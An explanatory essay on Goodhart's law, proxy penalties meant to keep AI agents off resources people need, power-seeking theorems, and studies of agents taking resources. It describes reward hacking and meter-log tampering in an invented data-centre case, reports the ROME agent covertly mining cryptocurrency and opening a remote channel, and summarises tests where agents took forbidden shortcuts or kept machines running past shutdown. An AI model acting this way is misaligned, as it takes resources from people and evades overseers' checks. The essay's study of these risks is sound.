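# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives in the design of AI resource incentives

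## Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to schools, hospitals, scientific publishing and artificial intelligence. It matters for AI because designers can rarely reward a system for exactly what they want. They reward it for a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and leave the system to find ways of scoring well. For example, designers would need a proxy if they wanted an AI to leave people the energy, water, land and computing power they depend on.

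Consider an invented case. An AI agent operates a data centre on the edge of a town: it schedules computing jobs, sets the cooling, and buys power and water. The designer worries that the site will take what the townspeople need. So the designer has drawn up a list of resources "used by people", which includes mains water and grid electricity, and has installed meters that record how much of each the site takes. Every day a program works out the agent's reward:

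R = output − β × (metered draw on listed resources)

Output is the value of the finished jobs. The metered draw is the sum of the readings, converted to a common unit. β (beta) is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. At β = 2, one unit of draw cancels two units of output. The agent has little reason to save water if β is tiny, but when β is huge, the best-scoring plan may be to run nothing.

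Suppose the agent compares three plans for a day. One draws water from a private borehole, which has no meter and is not on the list, though it taps the same aquifer as the town's waterworks.

| Plan | Output | Real draw | Metered draw | R at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, mains water | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Reduced load, mains water | 90 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Full load, mostly borehole water | 100 | 30 | 5 | 90 |

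The borehole plan scores highest even though it takes as much from the town as the most wasteful plan. A heavier penalty (a larger β) would increase its lead over the reduced-load plan, because the borehole plan scores 100 − 5β and the reduced-load plan scores 90 − 10β, a gap of 10 + 5β.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, and the *reward* is a numerical score, R, for those actions. A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it observes (temperatures, the queue of jobs, the price of power) into actions. In *training by reinforcement*, the agent tries actions, the program computes R, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high R become more likely. This favours policies that have scored well in the past, which is different from giving the agent the formula for R as its goal.

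The *true objective* is what the designer wants, here that people keep the resources they need and can use them. A full reservoir doesn't help a household if the data centre's pumps have lowered the pressure in its pipes. The penalty on metered draw is the *proxy* for this objective. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, adopts a model from earlier work in which a true utility function u depends on n features of the world, while a proxy utility function û depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. A proxy can also combine features by a cruder formula, or track a different feature that correlates with the one that matters. The data-centre penalty simplifies in all three ways. It omits the borehole, it trades water against electricity at a fixed rate even in a drought, and its meters record the site's intake, which only correlates with what comes out of people's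 taps.

*Optimisation pressure* is how widely and how hard a system searches for ways to raise its score. An agent that compares three plans puts little pressure on R, and one that simulates a million plans overnight puts a lot. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a small decision problem to explain why the amount matters. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the chooser's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average. But a chooser who takes the highest estimate will pick a losing action about nine times in ten, because the errors are large enough that at least one of the five bad actions will usually seem better than all the good ones. The error in the highest estimate tends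 to grow with the number of options.

The same reasoning applies to a reward formula. A search for high R favours places where R overstates the true value, so an agent can end up at the borehole without any ill will towards the townspeople. However, Arbital gives no exact conditions for this and includes a case in which hard selection works well. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. The law therefore describes a tendency, and its strength depends on how the errors are distributed.

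### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, commented on this in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, where his papers included *Problems of monetary management* (1975). He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

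A first-person account reprinted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes Goodhart's remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The account also offers a two-part explanation for the law. People subject to a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to show that they have met it, so they may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. The second part applies to the data-centre case, where a company that publishes its low meter readings has little reason to look for a borehole.

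The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law, early versions of which date to 1969. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples is a Soviet nail factory that made the largest nails when planners judged it by weight and the smallest when they judged it by the number of nails. In another, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to its questions. The contractors defended themselves by pointing out that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

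The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern was writing about examinations, and argued that the more everyone expects a good degree result, the less anyone can learn from it about individual students. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before under the name "Goodhart's law". Strathern's sentence is often misattributed to Goodhart. Neth, for example, quotes it with a citation to Goodhart's 1975 paper.

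The difference between the two sentences matters for design. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that Goodhart was making a narrow point about policies that steer by proxies for the hidden state of a complex system. Strathern's version covers every measure, and taken literally it is false. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. A campaign to eliminate smallpox can count smallpox cases without making the count less reliable. In both examples the target is the thing people care about. The data centre's penalty is much closer to Goodhart's original problem. Before the agent was deployed, the designer may have noticed that the town had plenty of water when large sites drew little from the mains. That was an observed statistical regularity, and the reward now puts pressure on it.

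### Gaming, tampering and other neighbouring terms

Goodhart's law describes a breakdown in the relationship between a measure and its purpose, without specifying the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, build on an earlier list of at least four mechanisms. The law also applies when no one is deliberately gaming the measure. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use the term "proxy failure" for all such cases, in biology as well as in institutions. They count any feedback process that promotes an increase in the proxy as optimisation, including natural selection. Several other terms in AI safety overlap with the law but have narrower meanings.

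| Term | Meaning | Data-centre case |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | A measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target | Low meter readings used to go with full taps; after a year of rewards for low readings, they no longer do |
| Specification gaming | A system meets the letter of an objective and misses its intent | The agent buys tanker water from a firm that fills its lorries at the town reservoir |
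| Reward hacking | Specification gaming by a system that trains on, or pursues, a reward signal | Over many training runs, the agent learns to cool the site in the seconds between meter samples |
| Reward tampering | A system interferes with the process that produces its reward | The agent edits the meter log, or overwrites the stored value of R |
| Negative side effect | A system damages something outside its objective as a by-product of its task | Warm waste water kills the fish in a nearby stream |
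| Goal misgeneralisation | A system learns a goal that fits its training and diverges from the intended goal elsewhere | The agent has learned to avoid one utility's supply; at a new site with another utility, it draws freely |

The border between specification gaming and side effects is not always sharp. Draining the aquifer is specification gaming if the agent turns to the borehole because its water escapes the penalty, but a side effect if the agent would have used the borehole anyway because the pump was nearer. An observer who sees only the falling water table cannot tell which happened. The distinction matters for fixing the problem because an agent that is gaming the penalty is likely to look for another gap when the designer closes this one.

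Goal misgeneralisation is less closely related to Goodhart's law than the rest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that it can occur even when the designer has specified the goal perfectly. Even with a complete list and flawless meters, the agent in the data centre could have learned the wrong goal from its training sites. Reward tampering is a different problem, because better meters give no protection if the agent can rewrite their output. Bengio and colleagues note that a leading developer has already seen one of its models try this and fail.

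### Why designers use proxies at all

The simplest reason for using a proxy is that nobody can fully measure the real goal. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, gave roughly this explanation in a 2023 interview with the University of Bonn, using the example of test scores as a stand-in for knowledge. Similarly, no meter can measure whether the people of a town have the water they need, because that depends on how much they need, the state of the pipes, next summer's rain and plans that some of them have not made yet.

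Often nobody can write the goal down either. Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of drafting a law without loopholes, because it seems impossible to state formally what separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour without listing every case. A designer could replace the data centre's list with the instruction "leave people what they need", but a program cannot compute a reward from that instruction until someone defines "need", and the definition will be another proxy.

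Davies adds that managing a system too large for one person to understand requires somebody to take measurements and act when the figures drift too far from normal, and a figure that triggers action is already a kind of target. Somebody who refuses to measure admissions to a university, or who measures them and does nothing, can hardly claim to care who gets in. Davies admits that the argument is not wholly rigorous, but it rightly requires a designer who rejects the metered penalty for its flaws to propose a replacement, since without one the agent maximises output alone. Davies also recommends targeting the thing itself wherever possible. A gauge of water pressure in people's homes would be a better basis for the penalty than a meter on the site's own intake, though it still would not account for next summer's rain.

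The most careful recent treatment in philosophy comes from a critic. Neth argues that, under plausible conditions, maximising a fixed proxy does harm in the long run, but grants that a proxy can be worth having, and offers a way to weigh the matter. Let s₀ be the world as it is and s* the state in which the proxy is at its maximum. Two quantities then describe what the proxy costs:

ideal proxy loss = (highest achievable u) − u(s*)

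actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*)

The ideal loss is how much worse pursuing the proxy is than perfectly pursuing the true objective, and the actual loss is how much worse it is than leaving things alone. If finding out what people need and pursuing it directly uses resources worth c, doing so is justified only when c is no greater than the ideal loss.

In a made-up example, the town's best achievable state is worth 100 and its present state 60. Finding out and serving everyone's real needs directly would use resources worth 30, leaving a net value of 70. If maximising the proxy leads to a state worth 80, the ideal loss is 20 and the actual loss is −20, so the proxy is better than both doing nothing and the direct route. If the agent finds the borehole and the proxy's maximum is worth only 40, the ideal loss is 60 and the actual loss is 20. The designer should then take the direct route,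 and even switching the agent off would be better than keeping the proxy.

This framing is sensible but hard to use, because both losses depend on u(s*), the true value of a state that the agent has not yet reached, and the designer chose a proxy because true value was hard to measure. Neth also gives two reasons to expect larger losses from AI than from people who follow the same metric: developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, and they deploy them at scale. A human manager on the same bonus formula might never think of the borehole. An agent that tries a million plans probably will, and if the company runs copies of it at five hundred sites, a great many wells can run dry because of the same gap in the list.

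## Whether AI systems seek resources they were not given

The metered penalty is useful only if the agent would otherwise take what people need. When β is zero, R equals output, so the agent scores the same whether or not the town's taps run. It seems natural to expect that such an agent would use the borehole, and perhaps also another company's computing time. This expectation began as an argument about which actions are useful for which goals, and researchers have since tried to prove it mathematically. Most tests of how trained systems behave are much newer.

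### The argument from usefulness

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings the following February, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. It describes several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. One is a drive to acquire resources, and the argument for it needs four premises:

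1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Energy, materials, computing power and money help with nearly every goal.
3. The agent's goal gives no weight to what other people need.
4. Some of the resources people use are cheap enough to take that the agent gains on balance.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to take resources from people, almost regardless of its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later version of the argument, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so its goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from using them first.

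The argument assumes that taking a resource helps an agent's objective more than it hurts it, which is easy to overlook. A chess robot that robs a bank may well be switched off, and it could then no longer play. The data centre's borehole is more worrying because the agent gives up only the electricity to run the pump.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this treats two claims as one: that money would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people,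 fairness and the law. The argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity depends on an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

The case for a resource-avoidance reward requires a much weaker claim than the catastrophic one Thorstad criticizes. An agent that is not trying to rule anyone can still take a town's water if it gives the town too little weight and the water is easy to get. Some of Thorstad's criticism therefore does not apply to this more modest worry.

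### A region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. Its model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent decides how to spend its resources across the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what resources the agent has at the next step. The agent cares about the state of some regions and is indifferent to others. If it can extract more resources from a region it is indifferent to than it spends there, and has a use for the surplus, its best plan is to take them.

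A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the data centre's site is one region and the neighbouring farmland is another. The agent starts with 10 units of resources, and each unit it uses on the site yields 10 units of output. The farmland holds 6 more units, and extracting them uses 1 unit.

Leave the farmland alone: 10 × 10 = 100

Strip the farmland: 10 × (10 − 1 + 6) = 150

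The proof is simpler because it assumes the agent gives no weight to the farmers' loss, but an agent that cares a little can behave the same way. Suppose stripping the farmland gains the agent 50 units of output, and the farmers' loss is worth 200. If the agent gives that loss a weight of w, where w = 1 is full weight, it will strip the farmland whenever 200w is less than 50. An agent that counted the farmers' interests at a fifth of their true value would therefore still take everything they had.

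The conclusion depends on the other assumptions. If extraction uses up more than 6 units, the agent leaves the farmland alone. It also gains nothing from the extra resources if its machines are already running at full capacity. Real farmers can lock their gates, go to court or offer to sell some of their water, all of which change what the agent stands to gain or lose. Tarsney (2025) argues more generally, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that a result with such specific rules about regions and resources gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

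### What most reward functions have in common

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total reward.

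Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power concerns the future. The factor at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

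"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options tends to have more power. If the possible futures from one state include a copy of those from another, perhaps with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. The paper also proves that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set by some other action.

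"Most" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles will favour the state with more options as will favour the state with fewer. Suppose the data-centre agent can stay within its water allowance, which leads to one final state, or secure extra water, which lets it choose between two others. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among the three final states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in a state that requires the extra water.

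The clearest application is to shutdown, which leaves an agent with no options. The extension to resources is much less secure. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not prove this, and Thorstad notes that they give no extended argument for it.

In another of his objections, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If defenders of the theorem accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that would make counting states a poor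 guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown relied on it.

Thorstad also questions why shuffling rewards should be evidence about a particular agent. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. That doesn't make the helper's kindness a matter of luck, because upbringing doesn't pick values at random. Training doesn't shuffle an AI's rewards either. This criticism seems right to me when applied to any forecast drawn directly from the theorem.

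 It has less force against the data centre, whose reward leaves out the town by design and not by an unlucky shuffle.

Tarsney tries to save what is true in the thesis. He drops the discounted rewards and considers an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of the final outcome. The agent's values are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it likes. He defines power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. If one option keeps open every lottery that another does and adds some, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Energy, money and computing power might extend the range in this way, though Tarsney admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

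Real choices usually close some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then both rank every pair of choices and predict what a random agent will do. Which choice gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. A second choice lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome, valuing it at 0 and the others at 1, can expect 1 from the first choice and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0, can expect 1/3 from the first choice and 1/2 from the second.

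Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone at a table would defer to anyone else's choice of pizza, each person has complete power over the order. But a litre of aquifer water used to cool a server is not available to a household. The claim that an agent's gains deprive people is therefore easier to defend for water or electricity than for power in general.

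### The ROME incident

The theorems concern ideal agents, so they can't show how often trained ones take resources. A team linked to Alibaba has reported a trained agent doing so outside a planned test. *Let It Flow*, which the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team posted on 31 December 2025, describes the development of ROME, an open-source model that writes software and operates computer tools. In training, ROME ran code inside sandboxes, isolated environments meant to limit what it could reach.

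Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in their timing. When the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the model had started the relevant steps. ROME had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and had used processors assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or required by the tasks.

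The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is puzzling, because an instrumental action serves the agent's goal, while a side effect merely accompanies the pursuit of it. The team reports that the mining diverted computing power from training, and it is hard to see how mining could have helped ROME fix software. If it didn't help, the incident is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, though it still shows that an agent can use resources nobody gave it.

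The cause remains unknown. The team gives no count of the incidents and describes no experiment to explain them. ROME might have discovered the behaviour while exploring, copied something from its training data or followed instructions in a file it had read, and matching timestamps cannot show which happened. It is also unclear whether the episodes with mining received higher rewards. News stories claiming that ROME wanted to escape, or to earn money for itself, add a motive that the team does not report.

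### Taking a forbidden shortcut

Controlled tests can vary the circumstances, so they provide better evidence about causes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote worker might do. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget was running out, and the agent could request an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job under someone else's account, which had a larger quota. Other shortcuts were overriding maintenance controls or keeping a machine running past its shutdown.

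The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs then checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had used the shortcut. Agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

The versions differed in ways that help explain the behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure, and the other counts below follow from the differences they give.

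| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate from about 2% to 18%. When a permitted shortcut stopped being useful, cases fell from 17 to 1, which is the best evidence here that agents take things because doing so helps. Since that shortcut was permitted, 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule, and the headline figure overstates how often agents disobeyed.

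In most cases the agent tried the official procedure first. When GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after cutting costs, it took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

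These agents took credits to finish an assigned job and showed no sign of stockpiling them. The tasks were short, and no real colleagues would have been left short of credits. The test therefore supports a narrow version of Omohundro's argument, in which an agent takes a particular resource because it is stuck on its current task.

### Taking more than the task requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) tests for the opposite case, where the ordinary method is enough and the agent takes more anyway. The researchers made seven models administrators of a sandboxed Linux computer. Each model did a series of ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Some instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, and some warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

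Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, for power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or about 1.4%. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 5.56% rate may reflect confusion more than power-seeking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task in the queue without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither addition.

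The average score for resource acquisition, which includes unnecessary data collection and exploring the network, was 0.87%, compared with 2.38% for unauthorised changes to the system. Nobody else depended on the computer, so an agent that hoarded memory or storage deprived no one. The researchers also told the judge not to flag unneeded use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice, which would hide some excessive use. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, found no mistakes and assumed that the rest were fine.

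The low rate is still informative because the judge could detect obvious cases. It flagged all 40 runs of a separate check in which a model was instructed to seek power. Current models seem to rarely take extra resources in short, routine tasks that don't require them. However, the rate was 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer turns and 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20, and a data-centre agent would run for months.

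### Paying to leave others alone

A resource-avoidance reward is meant to make an agent give something up for the sake of others. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents will give up without one. In this game from September, nine models each drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the game stopped and the model had to choose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used 2 units. Each tractor had enough fuel to harvest the whole field without hitting anything.

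When the instructions listed morality among the things the team would be scored on, the share of encounters in which the models drove a tractor over animals ranged from 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). All nine models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Without the line about morality, the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over animals at least 84% of the time. The amount of fuel needed for a detour also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8.

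Brazilek and colleagues then told two Claude models that the treatment of animals would count towards the score. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6%, and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5% to 0.4%. This is encouraging for designers who want to include a harm in the objective, at least when the agent faces that harm as an explicit choice with a price.

The game also had a neighbour's field, which bears more directly on resource-taking. Its five crops were across a fence, and the menu labelled them as the neighbour's. After a delivery, they were closer than the team's own crops, and a trip to them used about 12 units of fuel instead of 40. Every model took some, with averages ranging from 1.9 to 4.3 per shift, and the morality instructions made no significant difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game did not pause to prompt the models about the crops as it did about the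 animals. They did not test that explanation, and since no rule forbade taking the crops, some models may have inferred that it was allowed. GPT-5.6 Terra, which drove over only 3 animals in 712 encounters, still took an average of three of the neighbour's five crops.

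## Proposals to steer AI toward resources people do not use

One way to stop an AI from taking resources people need is to let it get its resources elsewhere. A data centre that ran on sunlight in orbit and radiated its heat into space would not use a town's water. The idea is appealing because data centres on Earth can use so much power. Fortune (2025) reports that a medium-sized one can use as much electricity as about 16,500 homes. Some writers expect AI to move away from the resources people use on its own, and others want to help it do so.

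### A prediction, a subsidy and a reward

In 2025, the pseudonymous author mkualquiera posted *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, would end up wanting things that people can't use or even understand, which the author gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles". The ASI would move to places that suit computers, like asteroids, orbital platforms and the deep ocean, while people went on trading food, care and crafts with one another. Eventually it might seem to people as if the ASI had never happened.

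The basic idea predates mkualquiera's proposal. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) wrote that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar forecast in a speech described in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, reasoning that most resources are in space. mkualquiera adds that governments should prepare legal frameworks for an ASI's independence, agree with it on who uses which resources, and maintain essential supply chains that don't depend on it. In mkualquiera's view, the worst mistake would be to force an ASI to stay in the human economy, because it would then have to compete for the things people value.

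In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) says that what a superintelligence would do seems unknowable, but that he is not very afraid one will destroy humanity. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he asks why an AI that could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals would leave any for people. He makes a suggestion about letting AI modify its own desires, and also proposes speeding up the development of space, which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people. Companies have begun to use the same argument. When Google announced Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI satellites, Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, listed a smaller impact on "terrestrial resources" among the benefits.

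A resource-avoidance reward differs from these ideas because it changes the agent's goal. In the data centre example, it does so by setting β, the weight of the penalty, above zero. The prediction is that the agent will stop seeking the town's water even if β is zero. Smith's plan also leaves the goal unchanged and makes an alternative supply cheaper. If the prediction is right, the reward is unnecessary, so a designer who wants the reward can't cite the prediction as evidence that it will work.

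Neither author sets out a full argument for rewarding avoidance. It would need four premises:

1. The AI can meet its needs with resources that people do not use.
2. Those resources are cheap enough.
3. If an AI stays off the resources people use, people are well off.
4. Rewarding an AI for staying off those resources makes it stay off them.

### Whether there is enough elsewhere

The solar system has enough unused energy and matter for these proposals. According to Beals, the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates in electricity. Earth makes up only about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass.

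Several readers of the separation post replied that this matters little at the start, because an AI built on Earth is closer to everything there than to the asteroids. One reader thought a maturing ASI might block out the Sun for a year or ten to gain the computing power it needed to work out how to do without Earth. The post describes a possible end state, and mkualquiera agreed in reply that the transition to it would be extremely dangerous and that nothing guarantees people would survive it.

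The author also lists three conditions under which there would be no separation: the ASI might run short of resources before it has developed alternatives, something irreplaceable might exist only where people live, or the ASI's goals might specifically require things that people value. The author considers all three unlikely, but the shortage is hard to dismiss because AI is in that position now, dependent on chips from factories on Earth and mostly on power from the same grids as everyone else.

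AI systems also do most of their work for people, which is another reason it is hard to move them off Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, finds that satellites could soon be useful for processing data that other satellites collect. General computing for users on Earth is much harder to justify, and would require, among other things, that little data travel between the satellites and the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) predicts that limited bandwidth between satellites will confine them to running trained models, at least early on, so new models would still be trained on the ground.

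Moving AI to space would still use a lot of Earth's resources. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports an estimate that one gigawatt of computing in orbit, comparable to one large site on the ground, would need 12,000 tonnes of replacement computers a year. Delivering them would take about 2.3 flights a week by Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing. Forethought gives Starship's propellant load as 4,500 tonnes, so the flights would burn more than half a million tonnes of methane and liquid oxygen a year.

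### What it costs to go there

Launching a kilogram into orbit costs about $1,500 at present, by Forethought's estimate. Its model compares the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing for five years:

| Site | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
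| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Orbit can have the advantage because a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. But nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and the model assumes that about 9% of the computing power is lost each year.

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is less optimistic. He calculates that an orbital data centre could afford to spend between $250 and $1,000 per kilogram on launch and construction together, and that a dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. In a later paper that Tomaswick describes, Turyshev finds that even at $100 per kilogram, a data centre in orbit would cost 19–29% more than one on the ground. The costs would match only if electricity on the ground rose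 to about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial data centres pay in states like Texas.

Estimates based on current prices are even less favourable to orbit. TechTarget cites a model by Andrew McCalip, of the space company Varda, that in July 2026 estimated the cost of a gigawatt at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. These totals aren't comparable with Forethought's, which include $25.6 billion of computing hardware, more than McCalip's total for the ground. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that Google's head of data-centre energy thinks data centres in space could cost up to 100 times more than those on the ground.

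Orbit is not cheap enough yet, and experts disagree about whether a launch price of $100 per kilogram would make it so. Companies may build there anyway, because new sites on the ground can wait years for a grid connection. One chief executive told TechTarget that SpaceX only needs orbit to be faster than building on the ground. In late November 2026, the US communications regulator authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, the company must start by November 2033 and have half of them in orbit by November 2038. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it could house much of what companies build in the following decade, assuming that AI has not transformed the economy by then.

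Suppose that launch prices do fall and Smith gets his wish. Whether this protects the town depends on how much computing the agent has a use for. Imagine that each job is worth 10 and costs 4 to run in the town, while running it in orbit costs 6 this year and 3 in ten years' time. An agent with a fixed number of jobs will run them wherever it is cheaper. An agent that can always find more jobs will run them in both places, as long as both are profitable. The designer can keep either agent out of the town with a penalty on each job it runs there, but the size of the penalty differs:

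| Agent | Penalty needed, orbit at 6 | Penalty needed, orbit at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of jobs | More than 2 | None |
| Unlimited jobs | More than 6 | More than 6 |

Cheap space solves the problem for the agent with a fixed workload, but not for the unlimited agent. A chip shortage would change this, because every chip in orbit would be one fewer in the town, and the unlimited agent would have to choose between the two locations. Forethought thinks chips may become the limiting factor. But a shortage would be a weak safeguard against an AI that could build its own chip factories.

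### The sunlight argument

Nate Soares, who makes a similar point mathematically with a model of regions and resources, applies this reasoning to the whole planet in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an indifferent AI will consume the living things on Earth if they contain more energy than it takes to get at them, and that it will harvest the Sun too. He is answering an imagined objector who says an AI would leave Earth alone and mine asteroids, because Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe.

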